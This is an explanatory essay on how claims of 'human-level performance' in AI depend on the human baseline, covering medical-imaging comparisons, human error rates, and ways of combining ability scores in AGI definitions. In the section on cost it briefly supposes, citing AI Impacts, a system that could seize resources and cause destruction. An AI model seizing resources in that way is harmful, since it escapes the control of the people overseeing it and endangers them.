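# What "human-level performance" means: the average person, the expert, the best human or the rested expert

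## What a claim of human-level performance leaves unstated

AI researchers say a machine has reached "human-level performance" when it does a task about as well as people do. To support the claim, they usually give the same task to the machine and to a group of people, then compare the scores. The people's score is the human baseline, and the group they come from is the reference population. People differ a lot, and the same person does better on some days than others, so the baseline depends on whom the researchers test and how.

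In his lecture *understanding human level performance*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng illustrates the problem with hypothetical error rates for classifying medical images. An untrained person gets 3% of the images wrong, a typical doctor 1%, an experienced doctor 0.7%, and a team of experienced doctors who debate each image 0.5%. Ng's draft textbook, *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), gives the same example with 15%, 10%, 5% and 2%.

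Now take a machine with an error rate of 0.8%.

| Whose score sets the mark | Error rate | The machine, at 0.8%, is |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained person | 3% | better |
| Typical doctor | 1% | better |
| Experienced doctor | 0.7% | worse |
| Team of experienced doctors | 0.5% | worse |

The machine is the same in all four rows, and each row compares it with a human baseline. Real systems do score between such baselines. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that a Google model reached 57% accuracy in late 2025 on Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult diagnostic images. Trainees had scored 45% and board-certified radiologists 83%.

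Ng uses the team of doctors as the standard for human-level performance, at least for an engineer who wants to improve a system. The engineer would like to know the Bayes error, the lowest error rate achievable on the task, but nobody can measure it directly. If a team of doctors gets down to 0.5%, the Bayes error must be 0.5% or less. A typical doctor's 1% is a much looser bound, and the team's result shows that it is too high as an estimate.

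The choice of human benchmark affects what an engineer does next once a system gets good. Suppose the machine errs on 0.7% of the images it was trained on and 0.8% of new ones. Measured against the team, 0.2 percentage points of the training error look avoidable. That is twice the 0.1-point gap between training and new images, so the engineer should work on fitting the training images better. Measured against the single experienced doctor, the avoidable error is zero, and the engineer may well stop looking for ways to reduce the training error. With a worse machine (5% on training images, 6% on new ones), it hardly matters which doctors the engineer picks, because the advice is the same.

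For deployment, Ng points to a lower row, suggesting that a system that beats a typical doctor might be good enough to use in some contexts. He is right to be cautious, but the change of row makes sense. A hospital deciding whether to install the system wants to compare it with whoever would otherwise read the image, usually one ordinary doctor. A hospital that already sends its hard cases to a panel would have reason to use the panel's row.

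The example also settles several things that a real claim has to settle explicitly. Each row names a reference population and summarizes its performance with a single statistic. Ng further assumes that everybody works under the same conditions, that all kinds of mistakes count equally, that there is only one task, and that the cost of the team of doctors doesn't matter. Anyone who calls a real system "human-level" has made a choice on all six points, knowingly or not.

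### Chess, where the choices agree

In chess today, these unstated details don't matter, because the strongest programs are superhuman, meaning better than every human in the comparison, whether that is the average player, the professional or the world champion. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, an average tournament player is near 1500, the best humans are a little above 2800, and the strongest programs are at roughly 3700. Programs don't need expensive hardware to compete with the best humans. In 2009 one running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance rating of 2898. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. Humans now need a change to the game to win, as in 2020, when the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 after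 Komodo gave up a knight at the start of each game.

In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, by 5–3, but most of the games were fast. Rebel won the four blitz games, with about five minutes a side, by 3–1, while Anand won the two games at normal tournament speed by 1½–½. Whether computers could beat the world's second-best player in 1998 therefore depended on the time limit.

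### CheXNet, where they disagree

*CheXNet* (2017), by researchers at Stanford, describes an image classifier trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. They announced that it could detect pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The system is long out of date, but the paper gives enough detail to show what that claim depended on.

Four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, labelled 420 X-rays, and so did CheXNet. Stanford ML Group, which built CheXNet, scored them all on F1, the harmonic average of precision and recall. Precision is the share of cases flagged as pneumonia that really are pneumonia, and recall is the share of pneumonia cases that the reader flags. A perfect F1 is 1, and the score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a reader can't do well by flagging everything or almost nothing.

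The radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, and CheXNet scored 0.435. Whether that is human-level depends first on the statistic:

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of people, here 0.387. CheXNet is above it.
- The median is the middle score when people stand in order. With four people it is the midpoint of the middle two, here 0.374. CheXNet is above that too.
- A percentile is the share of the reference population that a given score beats. CheXNet beats three of the four, or 75%.
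- The maximum is the best score, 0.442, and CheXNet is below it.

CheXNet exceeded the average radiologist in the study and fell short of the best one, but neither result is very firm. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over the average ran from 0.005 to 0.084, which only just excludes zero. The intervals for CheXNet's score and the best radiologist's score overlap almost entirely, so a test on 420 images can't establish which was better.

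The choice of statistic used to summarise human scores can reverse a headline claim, but it gets little attention. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to justify using any statistic other than the mean or the one they used for the model.

The result also depends on the reference population. "Practicing radiologists" here means four people at one university, so a percentile can take only five values. The same score of 0.435 would presumably beat more than 99% of the general public, since hardly anyone can read a chest X-ray. Small samples like this are common. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) reviewed published comparisons of people and machines and found several that did not report how many people took part or how much expertise they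 had. One claim that a classifier had exceeded human performance rested on a single human annotator.

Even with the right number of people, the baseline can depend on a narrow piece of knowledge. In 2015 researchers declared a model the first to surpass human-level performance on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, because its error rate was below a human figure of 5.1%. ImageNet includes a lot of dog breeds. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that removing the dog classes takes the best human labeller's error below 1.3%, so the human level in that comparison depended heavily on how well the labeller knew dog breeds.

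Testing conditions also matter. The Stanford radiologists saw only the frontal view of each chest, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view, and they had no patient history. CheXNet worked under the same limits. This was right in one sense, and Google DeepMind's framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls for giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. But a radiologist without the patient's history is doing only part of the job, so a model that matches radiologists under those conditions may not match them at the full job. The same conditions can also affect people and algorithms differently. Cowley and colleagues point out that people tire over many trials while algorithms don't, so a researcher has to decide whether fatigue is part of what the test should measure.

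Similar problems turned up in language processing. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reviewed the benchmarks behind claims of superhuman language understanding and found comparisons that were unfair or favoured the machines. It concluded that no real evidence supported the claims, and that without properly designed tests, nobody could assert the opposite either.

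### What counts as an error

The Stanford team had no independent record of who had pneumonia, so they took the readers' labels as the truth and scored each reader against the others. A reader who was right when all the others were wrong would have lost points. As the paper describes it, each radiologist was compared with four other sets of labels, one of which was CheXNet's. The project page also describes a second procedure, which took the majority vote of three radiologists as the truth. The radiologists' mean F1 of 0.387 therefore largely measures how often radiologists disagree.

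Ng makes the general point in a letter, *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, using the example of inspecting phones for scratches. If a second inspector disagrees with the one who made the official labels on one phone in ten, "human-level performance" comes out at 90%, and a machine could beat that without being any better at seeing scratches. Ng advises having the inspectors agree on how long a scratch must be before it counts, which raises the human score without changing anyone's eyesight. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that treating human labels as the truth assumes that humans are better than any machine trained on them, so the test can't readily detect a machine that has surpassed them. The paper proposes a statistical method for estimating accuracy when the true labels are unknown, using only imperfect human labels.

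Even where the right answer is known, some mistakes are worse than others. RadLE 2.0, the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, gave 200 cases to 16 AI models and a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On correct diagnoses alone, the strongest models came close to the radiologists. The main score also reflected confidence. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost just as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. On this score the radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model got 758. Both scoring methods are fair, but a patient whose doctor will act on the answer should probably care more about the second.

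### Many tasks, and what they cost

CheXNet's headline claim concerned one disease, but a claim about AI in general covers many skills and requires a decision about how to combine them. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from a group that researches the future of AI, describes two ways to do this. Under the first, a human-level machine is at least as good as a person at each skill. Since a machine's skills are uneven, most of them will be far beyond human level by the time the weakest one reaches it, so the first machine to qualify will in practice be very superhuman. Under the second, the machine only has to be "competitive with a human", and extraordinary talents can make up for missing ones.

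Suppose a person scores 100 on each of three skills and a machine scores 250, 120 and 40. The machine's average is about 137, so it outperforms the person if strong skills can make up for weak ones. But if human-level performance requires matching the person on every skill, the machine won't reach it until its 40 rises to 100, however high its other scores are.

AI Impacts uses the first rule because the second is hard to define precisely. A company may pay more for a machine than for a worker, so judged by price even a microscope might be "super-human", though it has none of the agency or general cognitive ability that people are asking about. This is a good objection to using price as the measure, but it doesn't rule out every way of trading skills off. AI Impacts concedes that, under the first rule, predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies.

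It also matters whether the comparison is with one person's skills or with many people's combined. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. The test is based on abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have. It expressly does not use the combined knowledge of all such people, which would be a far higher standard that no living person would meet.

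As for cost, AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces a person's behaviour for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level. It may for someone worried that such a system could seize resources and cause destruction, but it obviously doesn't for someone asking whether it will take over people's jobs, since no employer would pay that much. AI Impacts also quotes a definition from the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers that covers both skill and cost, requiring machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Forecast dates change a good deal with wording like this. Human baselines can be expensive too, as with Ng's team of doctors, and Ng suggests in his textbook having a junior doctor label most images and saving the team for the hard ones.

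### Four standards

One response to these gaps is to abandon the phrase. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people vary so widely in culture, education and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point, and that the idea is a sociological comparison. This objection is fair when a developer claims only "human-level performance", but much weaker when the developer also states who was tested and how. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks developers to state both.

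*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shares much of the complaint but still measures AI against humans. It proposes replacing the single baseline with a scale based on the share of the world's population that could answer a question. If that share is *p*, the question's level is −log *p* in a chosen base. With base 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question. The weakness is that nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the researchers use a language model to extrapolate from people who took the tests. They could check those extrapolations within the existing samples, but not against the world's population.

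Most people who claim human-level performance use a single standard, usually one of four. The average person is the mean or median member of a stated population with no special training in the task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The expert is someone trained in the field who does such work professionally or in research. Some definitions require more than a typical expert; the "Expert" level in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for example, starts at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The best human is the highest scorer in a stated group or in all recorded history, though some comparisons, such as Ng's, use a team instead. The rested expert is an expert who takes the test with enough sleep, time, attention and motivation, and with the usual tools.

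## How often people make mistakes

Any person used as the standard for human-level performance will make some mistakes. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one, so it depends on what the researcher counts as an opportunity. If someone types 1,000 characters into a spreadsheet of 100 cells and mistypes two characters in different cells, the error rate is 0.2% per character and 2% per cell.

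### Simple tasks

Raymond Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) compiles error rates from several fields and reports that people usually get simple but nontrivial actions, such as a calculation or a line of code, wrong 1% to 5% of the time. His online collection of studies gives an error rate of about 1.5% for five-digit multiplication. People make fewer mistakes in mechanical actions. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives an error rate of 0.2% to 0.5% for typing.

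| Task | One opportunity for error | Error rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | A character or word | 0.2–0.5% | Research on writing |
| Writing | A sentence | 2–5% | Research on writing |
| Programming | A line of code | 1.9% | More than 6,000 code inspections in industry |
| Programming | A line of code | 3.7% | 2.5 million lines at AT&T, over eight releases |
| Building a spreadsheet | A cell | 3.9% | 14 laboratory studies of 967 people working alone |

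In the spreadsheet experiments, participants turned a word problem with a known solution into a spreadsheet, so the researchers could find every error. *What We Know; What We Think* (2008), a summary of such experiments with about a thousand participants, reports that 51% of the spreadsheets contained an error, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. Even on a task designed to be very simple, participants got at least 1% to 2% of the cells wrong. Code inspectors have no known solution to compare against and can count only the errors they find, so the true rates are probably higher than the reported ones.

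Spreadsheets in real use have the same problem. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, object that the accepted figure, errors in about 5% of formulas, rests on five studies, some quite informal, covering only 43 spreadsheets. Their own earlier inspections found errors in just 0.9% of cells, not counting fixed numbers typed into formulas. Panko points out that they spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, while the inspections that found rates of 1.2% to 2.5% took about a week each. The lower rate could mean that the spreadsheets had fewer errors or that the shorter inspections missed more, since nobody knows how many errors the spreadsheets really contained. The laboratory figure is safer on this point, though it comes from people doing exercises.

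These rates sound too high to most people because, according to Panko, we notice very few of our own errors. He describes a study of how often drivers hit the wrong pedal. Its director worried that this would happen too rarely to measure, but it happened about once an hour. Someone who judges a machine against an imagined careful person, rather than against measurements of real people, is likely to set the standard too high.

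### Predicting errors in nuclear plants

Emergencies at nuclear plants are too rare for anyone to count how often operators mishandle them, so engineers predict the error rates using methods known as human reliability analysis. The best-known is the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction (THERP), set out in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst breaks a job into separate actions, gives each one a probability of going wrong under normal conditions, multiplies that probability to allow for stress and inexperience, and then works out how the errors would affect the plant.

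Panko reproduces some of THERP's multipliers. Suppose a skilled worker has an error rate of 1.2% on a "dynamic" task, one that involves diagnosing a situation and keeping track of several things at once. The method then predicts:

| Stress | Skilled worker | Novice (under six months) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Optimum | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Moderately high | 6% | 12% |

Stress matters more than experience here. Replacing the skilled worker with a novice at most doubles the error rate, while moving the skilled worker from optimum to moderately high stress multiplies it by five. Written procedures greatly reduce the effect of stress, because on a step-by-step task the same increase only doubles the skilled worker's error rate. Very low stress also raises the error rate. If these multipliers are roughly right, test conditions can affect a human baseline as much as whether the researchers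 recruit novices or experienced staff.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) starts from a short list of general task types, each with a normal error rate, and adjusts that rate for bad conditions such as a shortage of time. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, *m*. The analyst judges what proportion of its full effect, *p*, applies to the case, then multiplies the error rate by (*m* − 1) × *p* + 1. A shortage of time has a maximum multiplier of 11. If the analyst thinks half the effect applies, the multiplier is 10 × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and a task with a normal error rate of 0.3% gets a predicted rate of 1.8%.

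A later nuclear method, SPAR-H, starts with separate error rates for thinking and for acting. Boring and Blackman explain that it adjusts these rates with eight factors, a few of which can improve performance as well as degrade it. Under a guide from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts must also account for dependence, meaning that one failure can make the next more likely, and apply a minimum error rate, so they can't predict that a person will practically never err.

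These figures are much less certain than Panko's counts. The NRC acknowledges that the field is often criticized because analysts treat human performance inconsistently and because different methods make different assumptions, which can change the result. A THERP prediction of 6% is better read as "several times worse than usual" than as a measurement.

Equipment also affects the error rate. One stated purpose of the Sandia handbook is to help users recognise equipment designs and procedures that make mistakes more likely. NASA's *Human Error, Skilled Performance, and Safety* warns that people who blame the operator for an accident overlook confusing information and badly designed interfaces. It adds that even the most skilled professionals sometimes make errors on familiar tasks.

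### Missed diagnoses

Reported error rates in radiology can differ by a factor of ten. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review, cites an average error rate of 3% to 5% in day-to-day work and 30% in retrospective studies, in which researchers re-examine old images. At a rate of 4%, the world's radiologists would make about 40 million errors a year on a billion examinations.

Much of the gap between 4% and 30% probably comes from using different denominators. Daily work includes many normal scans, while retrospective studies often include only patients who turned out to be ill. If a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, misses disease in 30 of the 100 that show it, and makes no other errors, the error rate is 3% of all scans and 30% of the scans that show disease.

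The review lists several studies of the second kind. In 1981 Forrest and colleagues re-examined earlier chest X-rays of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, and found that radiologists had failed to report visible lesions in 40% of them. This is a serious failure rate, but the researchers already knew the patients had cancer. In 1993 Harvey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge matters, using earlier mammograms of women later found to have breast cancer. Reviewers saw evidence of cancer in 41% when they read the images blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. The blind figure is the fairer one for judging the original radiologist, who didn't know the outcome either.

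Studies of second opinions don't have to select only patients whose disease was missed. *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT* compared specialists' readings of 70 patients' scans with the original reports and found no discrepancy in 65% of cases. Some of the discrepancies in the other 35% made no clinical difference, and a specialist can be wrong too, so 35% is not an error rate. The two specialists didn't always grade a discrepancy the same way, so the study used scores they agreed on.

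### The same expert, twice

Experts also disagree with themselves. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 high-resolution lung scans twice, looking for abnormal changes. They contradicted their own first readings on 11, 14, 15 and 21 scans (17% to 32%).

These contradictions give a lower limit on each radiologist's error rate, even if nobody knows the right answers. If every scan is either normal or abnormal, a radiologist who gives both answers for the same scan must be wrong once. The radiologist with 11 contradictions therefore made at least 11 errors in 130 readings, about 8%, and the one with 21 made at least 21, about 16%. The true rates could be much higher, because making the same mistake twice doesn't produce a contradiction.

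Finer judgements vary in the same way:

- For *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, one radiologist graded the severity of 1,208 chest X-rays twice. The grades matched on 69% of them and differed by one step on 30%. Only eight X-rays moved by two steps or more.
- *Multicenter Validation of Foundation Model Adaptation for Automated Pancreatic Tumor Delineation* measured how well tumour outlines on 30 CT scans overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical outlines. A radiologist who drew them again after three weeks scored 0.838 against the first attempt. Two radiologists scored 0.742 against each other.
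- *Inter- and intra-observer variability of software quantified bowel motility measurements* asked two experienced radiologists to repeat measurements of bowel movement. Their agreement with themselves was 0.71 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Five radiologists new to the technique agreed with one another about equally well, at 0.70, though the samples were small and the two groups did not measure the same set of scans.

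In the tumour study, a program whose outlines had an overlap of 0.80 with the first radiologist's would match that radiologist more closely than a second radiologist did, but less closely than the first radiologist did on another day. Its developers could reasonably claim that it had beaten one human baseline and missed another, but nobody would yet know which outline was closest to the tumour.

### Four things called error

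A person's answer can fail to match the official one for four quite different reasons.

One kind of error is a slip, where the person knows what to do but does something else, such as clicking on the wrong cell. Psychologists often call it a lapse when the cause is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. Another kind comes from a lack of knowledge, as when someone types the wrong formula because they believe it is correct. Panko uses a version of this distinction from the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason, who reserve the word "mistake" for a wrong intention. Asking again helps to tell slips from gaps in knowledge, because slips tend to come and go, while a person who doesn't know the formula will get it wrong every time.

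Slips may be a minority of errors, even in fairly simple work. In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of the errors in participants' spreadsheets were errors of logic, 23% were mechanical, such as typing errors, and 31% were omissions. Trying harder would presumably help with the mechanical errors and some of the omissions, but much less when someone had misunderstood the problem.

People also disagree when no answer is certain. In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, because the assistant's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic causes of imprecision in the observations, as Woods and Cook recount in *Perspectives on Human Error*. Maskelyne had treated his own reading as the truth, so he counted the difference as Kinnebrook's error. CheXNet's test had the same problem, because it scored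 radiologists against one another.

Finally, the answer key can be wrong, or a question can be ambiguous. Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which four have a wrong answer in the key and another six have two equally defensible answers but the key accepts only one. Someone who never makes an error would get the 90 sound questions right, lose the four with the wrong key, and on average match the key on three of the ambiguous six, for an expected score of 93%.

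In general, if a share *k* of the questions has a wrong key and a share *a* has two equally good answers, a person who makes no mistakes would score 1 − *k* − *a*/2 on average. An ordinary expert who slips on 2% of questions would score about 91% on this test. Most of the missing 9% would come from faults in the test, so it is not the human error rate. A machine that learned the key-writer's habits could score 97% without knowing more than the expert, as with Ng's scratched phones.

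The COVID-19 study found an effect of this kind when it scored each of six readers, some still in training, against the other five. The readers' measured performance changed depending on who supplied the answer key. A radiologist's own inconsistency sets a similar limit. The radiologist who read 1,208 X-rays twice would have scored only 69% on the second reading if the first had served as the key.

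A badly worded task can cause errors. In a spreadsheet experiment about the cost of building two walls, 53% of participants' errors were omissions, mostly of the number of workers in a crew, the hours in a day or the number of days. Panko blames the wording, which packed those figures into two short sentences and overloaded people's memory. The human baseline from that experiment therefore reflects the instructions as much as people's ability to build a spreadsheet.

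### What checking catches

People usually check important work before relying on it, so a first attempt can have a very different error rate from the finished work. Researchers who study typing count the errors that the typist corrects separately from those that remain at the end.

Even a "first attempt" normally includes some checking. Panko describes a 1984 study in which the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems. The students often stopped to check their work even when they didn't suspect a mistake, and in doing so they found errors they hadn't noticed. The 3.9% of spreadsheet cells that people got wrong in the laboratory were therefore still wrong after whatever checking they chose to do.

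People often miss errors when they check work. According to Panko's 2008 review, proofreaders catch 85% to 95% of typing errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". Estimates are lower for people working alone to check code, at 40% to 60% of errors in Panko's 2008 review and 20% to 40% in Panko's 2016 figures.

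His spreadsheet experiment compared individuals with teams. People working alone caught 63% of the errors, and teams of three caught 83%. Applied to a first-attempt error rate of 3.9%, those figures would leave about 1.4% of cells wrong after one reviewer and 0.7% after a team. (This assumes that the errors are equally easy to find in both cases, and that nobody introduces new ones while making corrections.)

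The three reviewers together caught 83% of errors, fewer than the 95% expected if each one's misses were independent of the others'. A single reviewer misses 37% of errors, so three independent reviewers would all miss the same one only 0.37³ of the time, or about 5%. The team did worse presumably because people tend to miss the same errors. If so, adding more reviewers of the same kind will help less than the multiplication suggests. Nuclear analysts allow for dependence for much the same reason.

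Some errors get past nearly everyone. In a 2004 study that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet developers searched for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10% found the three hardest, fewer than 60% found even the easiest, and nobody found all 14. By Panko's rough figures, reviewers catch 85% to 99% of slips and lapses and 40% to 60% of wrong formulas. They catch almost none of the errors in a spreadsheet's overall design, such as leaving out something the model needed, which the reviewer often hasn't thought of either.

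Aviation statistics usually count only the errors that led to incidents. AIN's *Data-entry Errors Impede Takeoff Safety*, citing studies by the US aviation regulator, reports that data-entry errors lead to an incident affecting takeoff performance about once in 100,000 flights. This figure leaves out every wrong entry that somebody corrected in time and every one that did no harm, so it doesn't mean that pilots' error rate when entering data is 0.001%.

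Software companies work hard to get their low final error rates. Panko estimates that they remove roughly 90% of the errors in a program during development. In 84 projects at 27 organisations, testing took 27% to 34% of all development resources, and Microsoft's teams reportedly spent 40% to 60% of their working time on it. If programmers get 2% to 4% of lines wrong at first, removing 90% of those errors leaves 0.2% to 0.4% of lines wrong. A machine that gets 2% of lines wrong would match a good programmer's first draft, but its code would contain five to ten times as many errors as the code the programmer's company delivers.

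## The average person as the standard

"Better than the average person" has a clear meaning only when the population is specified. Suppose 1,000 adults take a medical test with four options per question. Ten of them are doctors, who get 90% right, while the other 990 guess and get 25%. The mean score is 25.65% for all 1,000 adults and 90% for the doctors. A machine that scored 30% would beat the average adult, but it would be useless as a doctor because it would do only slightly better than guessing.

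The average depends on who is counted. Some researchers count everyone, as Romero and colleagues do with their scale based on the world's population, though that includes young children and people who can't read. Others count only adults with a certain amount of schooling, which deliberately raises the baseline. It is also common to use the average of the people who do the task, such as the average tournament chess player or Ng's typical doctor. This is often the most practical comparison, but those people have training or practice, so their average is already close to the expert standard.

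### Testing a representative sample

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, defines the standard unusually explicitly, as a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school diploma). The researchers chose this sample to cover a wide range of human ability and to predict how systems will do in real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire through schooling and fully develop only as adults.

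The procedure has three stages. In the first, testers give the AI system a broad set of tasks covering ten cognitive faculties. Eight of these are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

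The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The tasks should be private, so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data, and an independent party should check them. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

In the second stage, the people in the sample do the same tasks as the system, with the same tools. But if the system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. Letting the people search too makes the comparison fair, but then the test doesn't measure their memory either.

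In the third stage, the researchers score every person and the system on each faculty, then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats, which gives a profile of ten percentiles. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. According to the framework, a system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample.

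A machine that is "average or better" at all ten faculties is more of an all-rounder than most people. Half of people are above the median on any one faculty, but few are above it on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would be. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the share must be larger. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one person in eleven.

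The framework's highest profile is the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. The researchers considered using the highest score in the sample instead, which would be somewhat more demanding, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum comes from one person, so a single lucky result can raise it. It also tends to rise as researchers test more people, so the standard would depend on the size of the study. The best of 99 randomly chosen people stands, on average, at the 99th percentile of the population, and the best of 999 stands at the 99.9th. The 99th percentile is the same point in the population whatever the sample size, and in a sample of 1,000 about ten people score above it.

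Even a representative sample will probably miss some of what humans can do, so the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from a 99th-percentile profile. The framework is still a plan, and its profiles describe hypothetical systems. Its designers say existing tests have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### The well-educated adult

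*A Definition of AGI* sets a higher standard, a "well-educated adult", and scores some models. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that most major intelligence tests now follow. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scored all 100 would be an AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
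| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These results date from 2025 and apply only to those two OpenAI models. GPT-5's 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 points available for things a well-educated adult is supposed to be able to do, not that it beat 57% of adults. The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result because this is the ability to keep learning from recent experience, such as remembering the gist of a story or sticking to a correction.

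This adult may not be very ordinary. The sample questions on general knowledge cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Plenty of university graduates would presumably miss at least one of those, and a perfect score also requires calculus and the ability to keep a musical beat. Even if most educated people have each ability, few may have all of them, as with the ten medians in Google DeepMind's framework.

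### Can strengths make up for a missing ability?

Adding up the points is equivalent to taking the arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that this lets a system look general even if it fails completely at an essential ability. He argues that human abilities depend on one another (for example, reasoning needs working memory), so a severe weakness in one limits the rest.

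For example, two systems might take tests of three abilities, each marked out of 100. One scores 60 on all three, and the other scores 90, 80 and 10.

| How the scores are combined | 60, 60, 60 | 90, 80, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 42 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 24 |
| Weakest score | 60 | 10 |

All four rows are generalized means. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*). Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches −∞. The lower *p* is, the less a high score can make up for a low one.

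Fourati thinks the weakest score is too strict to be practical, because the total then moves only when the worst ability improves. He proposes calculating the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averaging the results. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (He starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, a point higher than the published total.)

Fourati is right that an arithmetic mean can hide a missing ability, but the geometric mean he uses instead is zero if any score is zero. To avoid this, he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That figure depends on the number chosen. With ten abilities, making the number a thousand times smaller divides the geometric mean by 1000^(1/10), which is almost exactly 2, so the 16% would become 8% without any change in the model. Fourati also points out that his totals are closer than the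 arithmetic means to the models' scores on some hard reasoning tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, where one version of GPT-5 got about 18%. This is weak support, because equal percentages on different tests don't necessarily reflect the same amount of ability.

Only a system with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100%, whichever mean is used. The choice of mean affects what people conclude from a partial score such as 57%, but anyone who wants to know whether an ability is missing can look at the ten separate scores.

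### If no person is perfect, why should a machine be?

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego used ordinary people to argue for a much bolder conclusion. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, answer their own question with a yes. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This takes breadth across many fields and real competence within them.
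2. Individual people have general intelligence.
3. No individual person is perfect, or an expert in everything, so general intelligence can't require either.
4. We judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
5. Current large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave well enough to qualify.

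They conclude that these models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fifth premise into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for their university. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. Johnson also mentions a separate test at the same university, in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans.

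The third premise, that nobody can do everything, is true, and it is a good reply to anyone who says that a machine isn't generally intelligent until it knows everything. But it doesn't imply that a generally intelligent system may lack an ability that almost everybody has. The abilities each of us lacks are mostly ones that many other people lack too, such as speaking Finnish or proving theorems. *A Definition of AGI*, however, gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new long-term memories, which nearly everyone can do.

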